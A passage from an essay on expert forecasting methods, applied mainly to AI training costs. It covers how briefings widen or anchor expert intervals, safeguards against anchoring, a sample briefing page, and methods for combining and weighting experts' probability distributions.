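The earliest deadlines don't help much in judging forecasters' accuracy either. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, a researcher who said 10% and one who said 1% will both look reasonable. Adding respondents does not solve this problem, because 1,700 researchers forecasting one event can still be scored against only one outcome. Asking a single forecaster fifty questions about next year's benchmarks would provide fifty outcomes, though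 related ones.

People may also disagree about whether the event has happened. Some researchers, for example, think that AGI already exists. The panel's majority vote would settle the question for scoring, but its members and standards could change over several decades.

The institute hopes to identify the panelists who forecast best on near-term questions and then see what they believe about other subjects. This would improve on treating every expert alike, but it assumes that skill at near-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting. Someone who accurately predicts next year's coding scores may know a great deal about how companies train their models. To predict when AGI as the panel defines it will arrive, that person would also have to judge when a system could outperform most lawyers, accountants and managers, and what it would cost to run.

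## The case for briefing experts before questioning them

Researchers gave dates for AI milestones that differed by decades depending on how the question was worded, and at least one superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel misread a question. People who favour briefings think interviewers can prevent some of these problems by giving experts information first.

A briefing that defines the quantity being estimated should move the experts' medians closer together. One that reminds specialists of influences outside their field should usually widen each expert's own interval. If a study reports only whether "uncertainty" rose or fell, readers can confuse disagreement among experts with each expert's own uncertainty.

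### Agreeing on the question

Experts who agree about every item in a budget can still give very different totals if nobody has told them which items to count. An analyst who saw only the totals would think they disagreed about the technology.

On its own, the phrase "spent on compute" in the 2022 tournament's question could mean the hardware's purchase price or only the share of it that the training run used up. For GPT-4, those two readings differ by a factor of twenty, far more than the experts' and superforecasters' medians differ.

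A definition that settles such choices carries little risk, because the expert learns what to estimate without getting a hint about how large the answer should be. Few people would object to it. They disagree mostly about reminding experts of outside influences.

### Reminding specialists of what they overlook

An engineer who plans training runs may know a lot about chips but very little about power-station permits or what investors will tolerate. The largest run of 2030 depends on all of these. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters with low estimates mostly started from the price of a recent run, while those with higher estimates asked what the richest companies could afford. A briefing page on company finances would have introduced every forecaster to the second approach.

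The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has a similar problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the institute recruits prominent experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, and asks them about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Few people specialize in all three, so an economist, for example, may need help with a question about benchmarks.

A reminder can change an interval a lot without changing anything the expert believes about the technology. Suppose an engineer expects the most expensive run of 2028 to cost $2 billion, with a 90% interval from $1 billion to $4 billion. The engineer has assumed that money and electricity will be available. After a briefing, the engineer sees a 20% chance that a shortage of one or the other will cut the cost to a quarter of what it would have been. If costs follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic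 scale) in each case, combining the two cases gives these results:

| What the engineer considers | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology only | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| A 20% chance that the cost is a quarter as large | $0.4 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| A 20% chance that the cost is four times as large | $1.0 billion | $2.3 billion | $10.6 billion |

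The top of the interval is four times the bottom before the briefing and about ten times the bottom afterwards. In the last row, the briefing instead describes a government project or a rush of new investment that could quadruple the cost. The top is again about ten times the bottom, but the interval extends upward instead of downward. If the run costs $6 billion, only the last interval contains the true value.

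The choice of topics therefore matters as much as the decision to brief. The 2022 forecasts for the largest training run were probably too low, so a briefing that described only obstacles would have widened the intervals downward instead of upward.

### The pilot by Savage and colleagues

Energy forecasts suggest that specialists overlook outside influences. Meng and colleagues thought that a sector-wide change in policy and markets had probably made the forecasts of 2019 costs too high. An expert could know solar cells thoroughly and still miss such a change.

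A general warning about overconfidence doesn't seem to be enough. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, describe seven solar experts whose forecasts missed the later costs even though the interviewers had warned them. Experts who hear such a warning learn that their intervals are probably too narrow, but not what they have left out.

Savage and colleagues therefore tried supplying the missing subjects. In a pilot study, they briefed forecasters on policy, economic and social factors that might shape a technology's future. These forecasters gave wider intervals than forecasters who received no help. Because the study compared people with and without a briefing, it is the most direct evidence that a briefing can counteract overconfidence.

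The finding is about the width of the intervals, and judging whether the wider ones were better would require known outcomes. They probably were better if these forecasters were as overconfident as most, but an interval can also be too wide to be useful. For example, a forecast that a training run will cost between $1 million and $1 trillion is almost certain to be right but is uninformative.

Comparing briefed forecasters with forecasters who had no help also leaves the cause uncertain. The briefed group may have used what they had read about policy and markets, or any serious reading may have slowed them down and made them more careful. A briefing on the many things that can affect a technology also suggests that the organisers expect wide intervals, and some forecasters may have widened theirs to comply. A third group with a briefing of the same length on the technology itself would help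 to separate these explanations.

Savage and colleagues use the pilot to motivate a larger procedure, which they believe might improve forecasts. The procedure alternates between specialists in the technology and people who know about public policy and technology adoption. The organisers repeatedly combine the two groups' judgements instead of briefing the specialists only once.

For AI training costs, the procedure might look like this:

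1. Engineers estimate the cost of the largest run of 2030 and list what they have assumed about money, chips and electricity.
2. Specialists in finance, energy and trade policy say which assumptions could fail, how likely that is, and what would follow.
3. The engineers revise their intervals and say where they think the other group has misunderstood the technology.
4. The second group responds, and the exchange continues until the answers stop changing much.

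A written briefing lacks the third step. An energy specialist might say that no site will have more than 1 gigawatt available, which seems to limit the size of a run. An engineer could reply that developers can split a run between several sites, and the two could then discuss how much that would add to the cost. With only a written briefing, the engineer might have accepted the limit or ignored it.

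Repeated exchanges take time, though, and people may defer to each other for bad reasons. In the 2022 tournament, the experts lowered their cost forecasts after discussions with superforecasters, and the lower forecasts were less accurate if GPT-4.5 counts. A procedure that brings in outsiders needs a way to keep specialists from giving up a correct view.

### Studies in which everyone got the same briefing

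Granger Morgan, one of the four people behind the pilot, also worked on the small-reactor study. The researchers in that study added background to the interview forms after testing the questions on non-experts, which is modest evidence that the original forms were not clear enough.

The experts still disagreed widely after reading the same descriptions. Because they had all priced the same reactors under the same assumptions, most of that disagreement was probably about what the reactors would cost rather than what the question meant. The descriptions didn't remove every misunderstanding, though, since one expert still included the owner's costs.

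Without an unbriefed group, nobody can tell whether the background material widened or narrowed the intervals. It is equally unclear whether the experts agreed closely on the large reactor because they had learned similar figures over their careers or because the shared material led them to think alike.

Medical researchers brief experts in a similar way. Gorelova, Rysankova and colleagues questioned eight immunology specialists about an artificial thymus, a treatment not yet tried on patients (*Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus*, 2023). Each specialist first heard a talk of about 15 minutes on the treatment, the purpose of the research and the two ways of stating a distribution. They could ask for clarification as they filled in the form.

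Specialists in a study by Gorelova and colleagues also disagreed after hearing the same introductory talk. Asked what percentage of patients would improve, two put all of their probability between 80% and 100%, while one thought 25% to 30% was most likely. The study compared two ways of recording answers, so it had no group that went without the talk. Briefing experts like this is ordinary good practice. Studies like these show that experts can disagree after a briefing, but we can't tell from them what the briefing changed.

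### A workshop measured before and after

In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017) questioned the same people twice about damage to two bays in New Zealand. These experts worked in, studied or campaigned for the area. The study used a workshop, which differs from a briefing because participants argue with each other as well as receive information, but the researchers measured the two effects a briefing is supposed to have.

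Each expert first ranked up to five risks to one use of the bays, such as fishing or shellfish farming. In an interview, the expert then gave a minimum, maximum and best estimate for each risk's impact, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 1 (people can no longer enjoy that use). The interviewer asked how confident the expert was that the true value fell within this range, and helped the expert draw a probability distribution.

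At the workshop, facilitators showed the combined results from the interviews and asked people to defend their views. The experts then filled in new forms privately, without discussion. Singh and colleagues analysed the answers of the 14 experts who took part in both stages.

They set out four possible results in advance, depending on whether each expert's interval widened and whether the experts' best estimates moved closer together.

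| | Best estimates move closer together | Best estimates move further apart |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals get narrower | Groupthink | Polarisation into confident camps |
| Intervals get wider | Clearer terms, with less certainty | General loss of confidence |

The experts' best estimates became more consistent, while their intervals widened substantially, by 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Part of the agreement came from clearer language. Before the workshop, many experts had scored "agriculture" as a risk because farming washes soil into the bays. Afterwards they scored "sedimentation" instead. They had been describing the same damage under different names. AI researchers can also use terms inconsistently, such as when they use "training cost" for different sets of expenses.

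The opposite movements also show why a single measure of uncertainty can mislead. Suppose an analyst pools several experts' distributions with equal weight. On a logarithmic scale, the spread of the pool follows from two parts:

pooled variance = variance of the experts' medians + average variance of each expert's own distribution

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if the experts' medians have a standard deviation of 0.8 and each expert's own distribution has one of 0.4, the pool has a standard deviation of √(0.64 + 0.16), or about 0.9. Suppose a briefing swaps the two, so that the medians have a standard deviation of 0.4 and each expert's own distribution has one of 0.8. The experts now understand the question in the same way and report much more uncertainty, but the pool's standard deviation is still about 0.9, so neither change is visible in the pooled range.

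The New Zealand study had no comparison group that simply answered twice, so some of the widening could have come from having a second chance to think or from seeing that other people disagreed. The true impacts were also unknown, so the study can't show whether the second answers were more accurate. Its prepared list of ten risks was also incomplete. Five of the experts added eight more, including disease and poor regional planning, but experts who trusted the list more might not have looked beyond it.

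### Data, machine forecasts and training

Researchers have run larger experiments on forms of help related to briefing, mostly using questions about world events. The answers were known within months, so the researchers could measure accuracy.

*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a system that gave people historical data and machine forecasts. Over eight months, 1,085 users answered 398 questions on subjects such as oil prices, flu cases and armed conflict. The researchers randomly varied what users could see. Some saw a graph of past data, some also saw statistical models' predictions, and some could interact with the models. Users did not have to use any of this information in their answers.

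Skilled forecasters who saw the machine forecasts were more accurate than those who saw only the historical data. The whole system, which also combined human and machine forecasts automatically, was more accurate than a comparison group with no machine predictions. Benjamin and colleagues cite earlier research in which seeing past data made individual forecasts less erratic, and a graph worked better than a table when the data had a clear trend.

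The experiment is good evidence that people can use supplied numbers well. But it supplied machine forecasts, which are much closer to answers than descriptions of policy or markets, and it measured accuracy on short-range questions rather than the width of an interval for a cost ten years away. Only about 45% of the questions had an obvious series of past data. The researchers also trained users to weigh different sources, partly to stop them from relying too heavily on the models.

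The closest equivalent for AI training costs would be a chart of past costs with a trend line. In October 2022, the choice of which systems to include would have changed the line's projection for the end of 2024 by a factor of about four, so whoever drew the chart would have made an important part of the forecast.

Training in how to forecast is another kind of help. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, entered a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of the questions were about political events between a month and a year ahead, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone.

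Mellers and colleagues (2014) used the tournament to test training, teamwork, and the grouping of the best forecasters into elite teams. They randomly assigned forecasters to the training and team conditions. The training taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. Training and teamwork each improved calibration and the forecasters' ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

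This training taught people a method they could apply to any question, rather than facts about a subject such as the South China Sea. A briefing supplies such facts. An AI engineer could benefit from both, but the training's success doesn't prove that briefings work. The participants also differed from those in a typical elicitation. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, points out that the project recruited thousands of people who made nearly a million forecasts, and that it is hard to know how far their overconfidence carries over to national security officials. The same doubt applies to laboratory staff.

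Another experiment came closer to a real briefing because it randomised which experts received facts about the subject itself. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, researchers asked 280 experts from universities and policy institutions in the United States and Pakistan to forecast the effect of a programme in Pakistan. The programme used communications technology to make politicians more responsive, and a small trial of it had already found no effect. The researchers randomly varied whether experts heard about the trial and its result before forecasting. They later told experts the result and let them revise their forecasts.

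The experts were far too optimistic about the programme, and the information about the earlier trial barely changed their forecasts, even though it was highly relevant. Those who claimed expertise in the subject were especially resistant to it. This is a serious problem for the case for briefings, although the pilot by Savage and colleagues suggests that specialists will use information from outside their field. Perhaps people accept information they had never considered more easily than evidence against something they already believe.

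### Whether more detail makes experts more confident

Some people expect technical briefings to narrow experts' intervals, the opposite of the effect in the pilot. An expert who has just read ten pages on chips and networks may feel well prepared, even if those pages contain little that helps to predict the cost.

Psychologists have measured this effect in a very different setting. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* cites a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp among its evidence of flaws in expert judgement. Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, the life story of a young man in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and said how confident they were. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have scored 20%.

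Oskamp's readers learned more about the man, but not what they needed to answer the questions. A detailed briefing on AI hardware might have the same effect, but applying the result to AI engineers and training costs is conjecture, because Oskamp's questions had fixed options and concerned a person's life, and most of his participants were students.

More recent studies compare people who know a subject well with people who know it less well. They don't test the effect of a briefing, because the researchers didn't provide the knowledge, and specialists may differ from others in many ways. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied forecasts for 100 research projects and found that expertise in the field did not make people more accurate. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

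*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared researchers' forecasts for studies in their own area with those for other studies. In their own area, 63% of forecasts put the chance of a result holding up in a repeat experiment by others at 75% or more, compared with 51% for other studies. Researchers scored slightly worse in their own area, though the difference could have been due to chance.

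These figures are better evidence of optimism than of greater confidence. Greater confidence alone would produce more very low forecasts as well as more very high ones. But only 8% of the cancer researchers' forecasts in their own area were at or below 25%, compared with 15% elsewhere. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts for health technology, cites a similar pattern in large German and Austrian surveys from the 1990s, in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were also the most optimistic. However, expertise can improve accuracy, according to the same review, so the evidence on specialists is mixed.

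Oskamp's result and the pilot's can both be right, because the two studies gave participants different information. Oskamp supplied more and more detail about one case, which may have made a single story seem complete. Savage and colleagues described outside forces that could change the story. If this is right, a briefing on utilisation and chip prices would tend to narrow an engineer's interval, while one on investors and electricity would tend to widen it.

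Experts can also be justified in narrowing their intervals after learning technical details. An outsider estimating what DeepSeek-V3 cost to train could reasonably give a narrower range after learning the run's utilisation, because the run was over and utilisation was one of the few unknowns left. But the exact utilisation of an old run is very little help in predicting the budget, chips or number of operations for a run in 2030. An expert who gave a much narrower interval for the 2030 run after learning that figure would be making the same mistake as Oskamp's readers.

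## The case that a briefing anchors experts

A briefing on AI training costs would mention what a recent run cost. The main objection to briefings is that experts may then keep their estimates close to that figure. If ten experts give similar answers, a reader may treat them as ten independent judgements even though much of the agreement came from the briefing's figure.

The best-known evidence of this effect is an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* (Bornmann and Ganser, 2025) describes it. An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25%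 among people whose number was 10 and 45% among people whose number was 65.

Researchers have repeated the finding many times. Bornmann and Ganser cite an analysis of 2,131 results in which the average effect was 0.88 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical person in one group gave a higher answer than about 81% of the other group. Correcting for unpublished studies reduced the effect only slightly, but results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

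### Professionals judging in their own field

*The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, a review of research on four occupational areas, describes an experiment in which an irrelevant number swayed judges in their own field. The judges read about a serious personal injury and estimated how much they would award the victim. Half of them first ruled on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that the damages fell short of $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000, even though the minimum has nothing to do with how badly the victim was hurt. A few very large awards could account for some of the gap, since these are averages and not medians.

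A larger trial showed pathologists a colleague's opinion instead of an irrelevant number. Elmore and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, randomly assigned specialists in skin disease to one of five sets of 18 biopsies. According to Healio (2022), 149 specialists made 5,322 diagnoses in two rounds. In the first round they saw only the biopsies. More than a year later they saw the same biopsies with another experienced specialist's diagnosis, and their own diagnoses moved towards it.

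Some dermatopathologists moved from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one after seeing an earlier diagnosis. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports that the effect was similar among specialists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Most participants preferred to see the first diagnosis when giving a second opinion, but Elmore and colleagues recommend hiding it if the aim is an independent opinion.

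Bornmann and Ganser's own experiment found a much smaller effect. They asked 12,041 scientists to rate the quality of a paper they had once cited, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some scientists received a random access code between 1 and 99 and first said whether the paper deserved a higher or lower rating than the code. Each additional ten points on the code raised the rating by about one point. Among scientists who knew that the researchers were using the code as an anchor, the same increase raised the rating by 0.7 points. The difference between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance, so the disclosure may not have reduced the anchoring.

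Knowing the paper well did not protect the scientists from anchoring either. But in an earlier study by the same team, where respondents only typed in the code and did not compare it with the paper's quality, the code had no detectable effect. The two studies differed in other ways too, so this is only a hint that a figure mentioned in passing anchors experts less than one an interviewer asks them to discuss.

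None of these experiments concerned the cost of technology, and apparently no published experiment has varied a cost figure in a briefing on AI training.

### Measuring the pull of a number

An anchoring index puts such results on a common scale. It compares the answers of two groups that saw different numbers:

anchoring index = (difference between the groups' median answers) ÷ (difference between the numbers shown)

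Suppose one group of experts reads that a recent run cost $100 million and gives a median of $220 million for the next one. Another group reads $500 million and gives $340 million. The index is:

($340 million − $220 million) ÷ ($500 million − $100 million) = 0.3

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the number did. The judges' experiment had only one number, so the table shows how much of the distance to $75,000 their average award moved.

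| Who judged | Number shown | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Participants estimating African membership of the United Nations | 10 or 65 | 0.36 |
| Judges awarding damages | $75,000 or none | 0.31 |
| Scientists rating papers, purpose of the code hidden | Random code from 1 to 99 | 0.10 |
| Scientists rating papers, purpose of the code disclosed | Random code from 1 to 99 | 0.07 |

For training costs, it is usually better to calculate the index from logarithms. Suppose one group sees $100 million and answers $220 million, while the other sees $10 billion and answers $1 billion. The ordinary index is only 0.08, although the second group's answer is more than four times the first's. The logarithmic index is 0.33. In the earlier example, where the numbers were closer together, the logarithmic index is 0.27, nearly the same as the ordinary one.

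### Learning from a number

A high index does not prove that experts are biased, because they may have good reason to move. Suppose an expert's median is $200 million, with a 90% interval that extends a factor of five either way. The expert then reads an independent estimate of $500 million for the same run, which has a 90% chance of being within a factor of four of the truth. If both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the estimate deserves this much weight:

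(ln 5)² ÷ ((ln 5)² + (ln 4)²) = 0.57

The expert should move 57% of the way on that scale, to about $340 million. An expert who moved only 30% of the way would give the estimate too little weight. The estimate should get less weight if the expert had already taken it into account, or if it was for a past run and the question was about a future one.

A number from a wheel of fortune deserves no weight, so any move towards it is bias. A researcher can test experts in the same way by showing them a cost figure and telling them a computer drew it at random. But experts who ignore a random figure might still rely too much on a published one. To test for that, the researcher could randomly assign half of them to see a low published estimate and half to see a high one. Any systematic difference between the groups would then be due to the estimates, and the researcher could compare the index with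 the weight the estimates deserved.

An experienced colleague's diagnosis is relevant evidence, so the pathologists may have had good reason to move towards it. The researchers could tell that doing so did harm in some cases only because they knew which diagnoses were correct. How much harm this would do in ordinary practice depends on how often first diagnoses are wrong.

Bornmann and Ganser also showed some scientists how often other researchers had cited the paper. These counts were true and at least loosely related to quality, but they had no detectable effect once the analysis compared ratings of the same paper. The counts may have added nothing to what the scientists already knew. However, the estimate was imprecise, and the data would also fit an effect nearly as large as that of the random code.

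Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens, and some of their explanations fit briefings better than others. People may assume that whoever supplied a number thought it was useful, which is usually true of a briefing. A number may also bring to mind facts that fit it, so an expert who reads "$500 million" thinks of reasons a run might cost that much. Or the number may change how people use the answer scale without changing their opinion. That could explain some of the access code's effect, because the code and the ratings covered almost the same range, but it seems less likely when the answer is in dollars.

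### Agreement that comes from the document

A shared figure can be a problem even if every expert gives it reasonable weight. Suppose ten experts are each typically wrong by a factor of two, with errors independent of one another, and a published figure is typically wrong by the same factor. If the experts see the figure, each moves halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale, which is the best each can do alone.

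| | One expert's typical error | Typical spread between experts | Typical error of the ten experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure not shown | factor of 2.0 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 1.2 |
| Figure shown | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.4 |

The figure makes each expert more accurate but the average less accurate, because all ten now share its error. Their answers are also closer together, so an analyst who believed they were independent would expect the average to be wrong by a factor of only 1.1. Hiding the figure and counting it once afterwards, as an eleventh opinion, would be better. Real experts already share many errors, so hiding the figure would help less than it does in this example.

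Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) caution in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* that experts given a summary of the literature may rely mainly on the material in it. Their guidance still allows a briefing document to include a summary, as well as describe the problem and its uncertainties, list key literature, explain the procedure and describe common biases. They are experienced practitioners, but they cite no experiment to support the warning. One team they describe, which studied air pollution, included a summary anyway.

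Estimates can cluster around a shared starting point without any briefing. Abdulla inferred that published cost estimates for small reactors fell within a narrow range because the estimators had either started from the cost of large reactors or consulted only a few experts. Nobody had varied the starting point to test which explanation was right. Starting from large reactors may also have been reasonable for the bigger of the two small designs Abdulla asked experts about, since their median estimates of its cost per kilowatt covered much the same range as their medians for a large reactor.

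### How well the safeguards work

There is little evidence that safeguards against anchoring work. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 sets of elicitation guidelines and found very little in them about reducing bias. Other literature offered weak evidence that training reduces anchoring. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) lists whether such training works as an open question. A simple warning is probably not enough, since the access code influenced even scientists who knew its purpose.

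One safeguard is to ask experts for an answer before they read the briefing. Hanea and colleagues report that the three leading elicitation protocols all require private first answers, but this is to keep experts from influencing each other. In SHELF, the protocol O'Hagan uses, experts review a dossier of evidence before they answer, so any figures in it could already have influenced them. An answer given before the briefing would show what the briefing changed, and analysts could still use it if the briefing turned out to be misleading.

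The drawback is that the first answer can itself become an anchor. Data from IDEA, another of the three protocols, suggest that experts hold strongly to their first answers and change them only when they hear good reasons. This would make a stray figure less likely to sway them, but would also make a useful briefing less effective. In the air pollution study, the experts gave ratings, discussed them, then rated again and explained any changes. The organisers thought that most of the changes came from new arguments and a clearer understanding of the question, though Knol and colleagues accept that some anchoring may have remained.

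In an experiment by Bojke and colleagues using simulated medical data, people who changed their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers were no more or less accurate than people who kept theirs. Those who chose to revise may have differed from the others to begin with, so this doesn't show that revising is useless.

Leaving a central estimate out of the briefing removes that anchor for experts who have not already seen it. No experiment appears to have compared briefings with and without a central estimate, so the case for leaving it out rests on the anchoring experiments and on the problem of shared errors. Many AI experts will have read the published estimates anyway. Interviewers should ask which ones they remember, but only after they have answered, because asking earlier would itself anchor them.

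Organisers can also show several sources that disagree. Knol and colleagues recommend that a briefing balance different views, and conflicting figures at least make it clear that nobody knows the answer. But if a briefing gives estimates of $100 million and $500 million, experts may cluster around $220 million and treat the two figures as limits. If the true cost is $1 billion, their estimates will all be too low, and the briefing will have given them no reason to suspect it. Explaining why the sources disagree would probably help more than adding a third figure.

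An expert's own best guess can also act as an anchor. Asking for the lower and upper bounds before the median, as the reactor study did, protects against this. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan explains that the two bounds should pull the median in opposite directions, so their effects roughly cancel out. The interviewer also asks each expert to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside the range. If the expert would find that believable, the range is too narrow.

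Most of the support for asking experts for bounds before a best estimate comes from practitioners' experience. Hanea and colleagues call the idea that bounds improve the best estimate of a one-off event's probability sensible but insufficiently tested. Asking for bounds first also does little to prevent anchoring on a number in the briefing. An expert who has just read "$500 million" might set bounds of $100 million and $2.5 billion, a factor of five either side. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is still $500 million.

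Experts can also correct the document themselves. In SHELF, they read a draft dossier and send in missing evidence, which the organisers add to the version everyone uses. O'Hagan recommends a dossier mainly because people give too much weight to evidence that comes to mind easily. Experts do find gaps in prepared material; the panel in New Zealand added eight risks to a list of ten. But nobody seems to have tested whether adding evidence reduces anchoring, and it could make anchoring worse. If one expert contributes a cost estimate, all the others will see it in the final dossier. Organisers could share new facts and arguments with everyone but hold back new estimates until the experts have answered.

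One reason for the lack of evidence, according to O'Hagan, is that comparing whole protocols would require many real experts, random assignment, and enough questions in the experts' own field whose answers later become known. Researchers have generally considered this impractical.

### A one-page briefing on training costs

Suppose the organisers want to know the amortised hardware and electricity cost, in 2026 dollars, of the final training run of the costliest model released in 2028. They can first give experts this definition alone and record the bounds and then the median. The experts then read one page and may revise their answers. It could say:

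> The cost estimate should cover electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the final run uses up, but not staff, earlier experiments or failed runs. The cost depends on how many chips the run uses, how long it lasts and the price per chip-hour. At least one developer orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Developers now use more of their computing for reinforcement learning, during which chips are less busy. The cost could be higher than you expect if competition increases, a government pays for a run, or chips become more expensive. It could be lower if investors withdraw, power connections arrive late, or better algorithms make very large runs unnecessary. Which important facts are missing?

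The text contains no dollar figure, but it can still describe the kind of outside influences that widened forecasters' intervals in the pilot by Savage and colleagues. A list of three reasons for a higher cost and three for a lower one may still be unbalanced, because the reasons may not be equally likely or important. The organisers should therefore ask someone who expects high costs and someone who expects low ones to check the list.

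Some of the figures they leave out would reveal an estimate only in combination with others.

| Figure to withhold at first | Why |
|---|---|
| Estimated costs of GPT-4 ($40 million) and Grok 4 (about $500 million) | Experts could start from either and adjust too little |
| Projection of a $1 billion run by the start of 2027 | It is already a forecast of nearly the same quantity |
| Growth in cost of 2.4 times a year | Combined with Grok 4's cost, it gives $6.9 billion after three years |
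| Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours with a price of $2 an hour | Multiplying them gives the cost of the run |
| Chief executives' predictions and other experts' answers | They are opinions that the organisers can count separately |

Hiding these figures permanently would be a mistake, since forecasters in the 2022 tournament went wrong partly because they lacked an accurate figure for GPT-4. The organisers could instead provide the figures on a second sheet after the experts have responded to the first. The second sheet should state what each figure includes, whether it uses amortised costs or rental prices, and how uncertain it is.

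The experts would then answer once more and explain any change. An expert who moves from $2 billion to $5 billion might say that the growth rate was higher than they had assumed, a reason others can examine. The organisers should suspect anchoring if the expert can't give a reason, but they can't rule it out when the expert does, because people can invent reasons afterwards. The organisers should keep all three answers, because only those given before the second sheet can't have been influenced by its figures.

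Collecting three answers for each quantity takes time. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that experts can reasonably answer about 20 questions in a day. If each answer counts as a question, that is enough for six quantities, so the organisers may want to use the full procedure only for the most important ones.

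## Combining and scoring the answers, and testing a briefing

The experts' final answers give the organisers several probability distributions, but whoever asked for the forecast usually wants one. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, reviewed the ways of combining them and found no consensus on which is best. The same answers can produce a narrow interval or a wide one, depending on the method.

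### Averaging probabilities or percentiles

Suppose three experts estimate the cost of the same training run. Each gives a 90% interval from half to twice their median estimate, and each distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | $100 million | $200 million | $400 million | almost 0% |
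| Expert B | $250 million | $500 million | $1,000 million | 5% |
| Expert C | $600 million | $1,200 million | $2,400 million | 67% |
| Average of the probabilities | $130 million | $500 million | $1,860 million | 24% |
| Average of the percentiles | $250 million | $490 million | $990 million | 5% |

To average the probabilities, an analyst averages the three experts' chances that the cost will exceed a given amount, and repeats this for every possible amount to get a complete distribution. For $1 billion, the average is 24%. To average the percentiles, the analyst combines the three 5th percentiles, the three medians, and the three 95th percentiles separately. The table uses geometric means for this because the experts' distributions are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

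The two methods give almost the same median, but the top of the interval is 14 times the bottom when the probabilities are averaged and four times when the percentiles are. Averaging the percentiles gives an interval about as wide as a typical expert's own, however much the experts disagree. If expert C's figures were all ten times higher, the averaged interval would move up, but its top would still be four times its bottom. Averaging the probabilities adds the disagreement between the experts to their individual uncertainty. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) shows that the two averages always have the same mean and that averaging percentiles always gives the smaller variance.

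In extreme cases, averaging percentiles can produce a range that none of the experts believes. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Their averaged interval is 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely.

If every expert is well calibrated, averaging their probabilities gives a distribution that is too wide, according to research that McAndrew and colleagues review. But experts are usually overconfident, and the extra width partly offsets this. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared averaging probabilities with averaging percentiles on 49 elicitations that included questions with known answers. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the averaged percentiles as inaccurate in 28 of the studies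 and the averaged probabilities in two.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found that averaged percentiles did better than averaged probabilities on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, even where the latter were already overconfident. Those forecasters answer similar questions every quarter and soon learn the results. People who estimate the cost of AI training runs rarely learn the results, so averaging their probabilities seems safer.

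*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median of the experts' probabilities at each cost. In the example, this returns expert B's answer. The median is better calibrated than the average if the experts are independent and well calibrated, but colleagues in a small industry are unlikely to be either.

Even someone who wants a single figure should ask experts for full distributions. In an American study of food poisoning, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. Averaging the experts' medians gave 533, while averaging their distributions and then taking the median gave a figure quite close to 200. Across all 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that the errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those from averaging distributions.

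Sometimes the organisers should not combine the answers. Hanea and colleagues mention the argument that answers from experts of different schools of thought should be reported separately. If expert A thinks investors will withdraw and expert C thinks they won't, a government may learn more from both forecasts than from a median of $500 million.

### Weighting experts by their record

Both averages count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions or will learn them soon, but the experts must not know them when they respond. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the calculation.

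An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The analyst counts where the true values actually fell and calculates:

statistic = 2 × M × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

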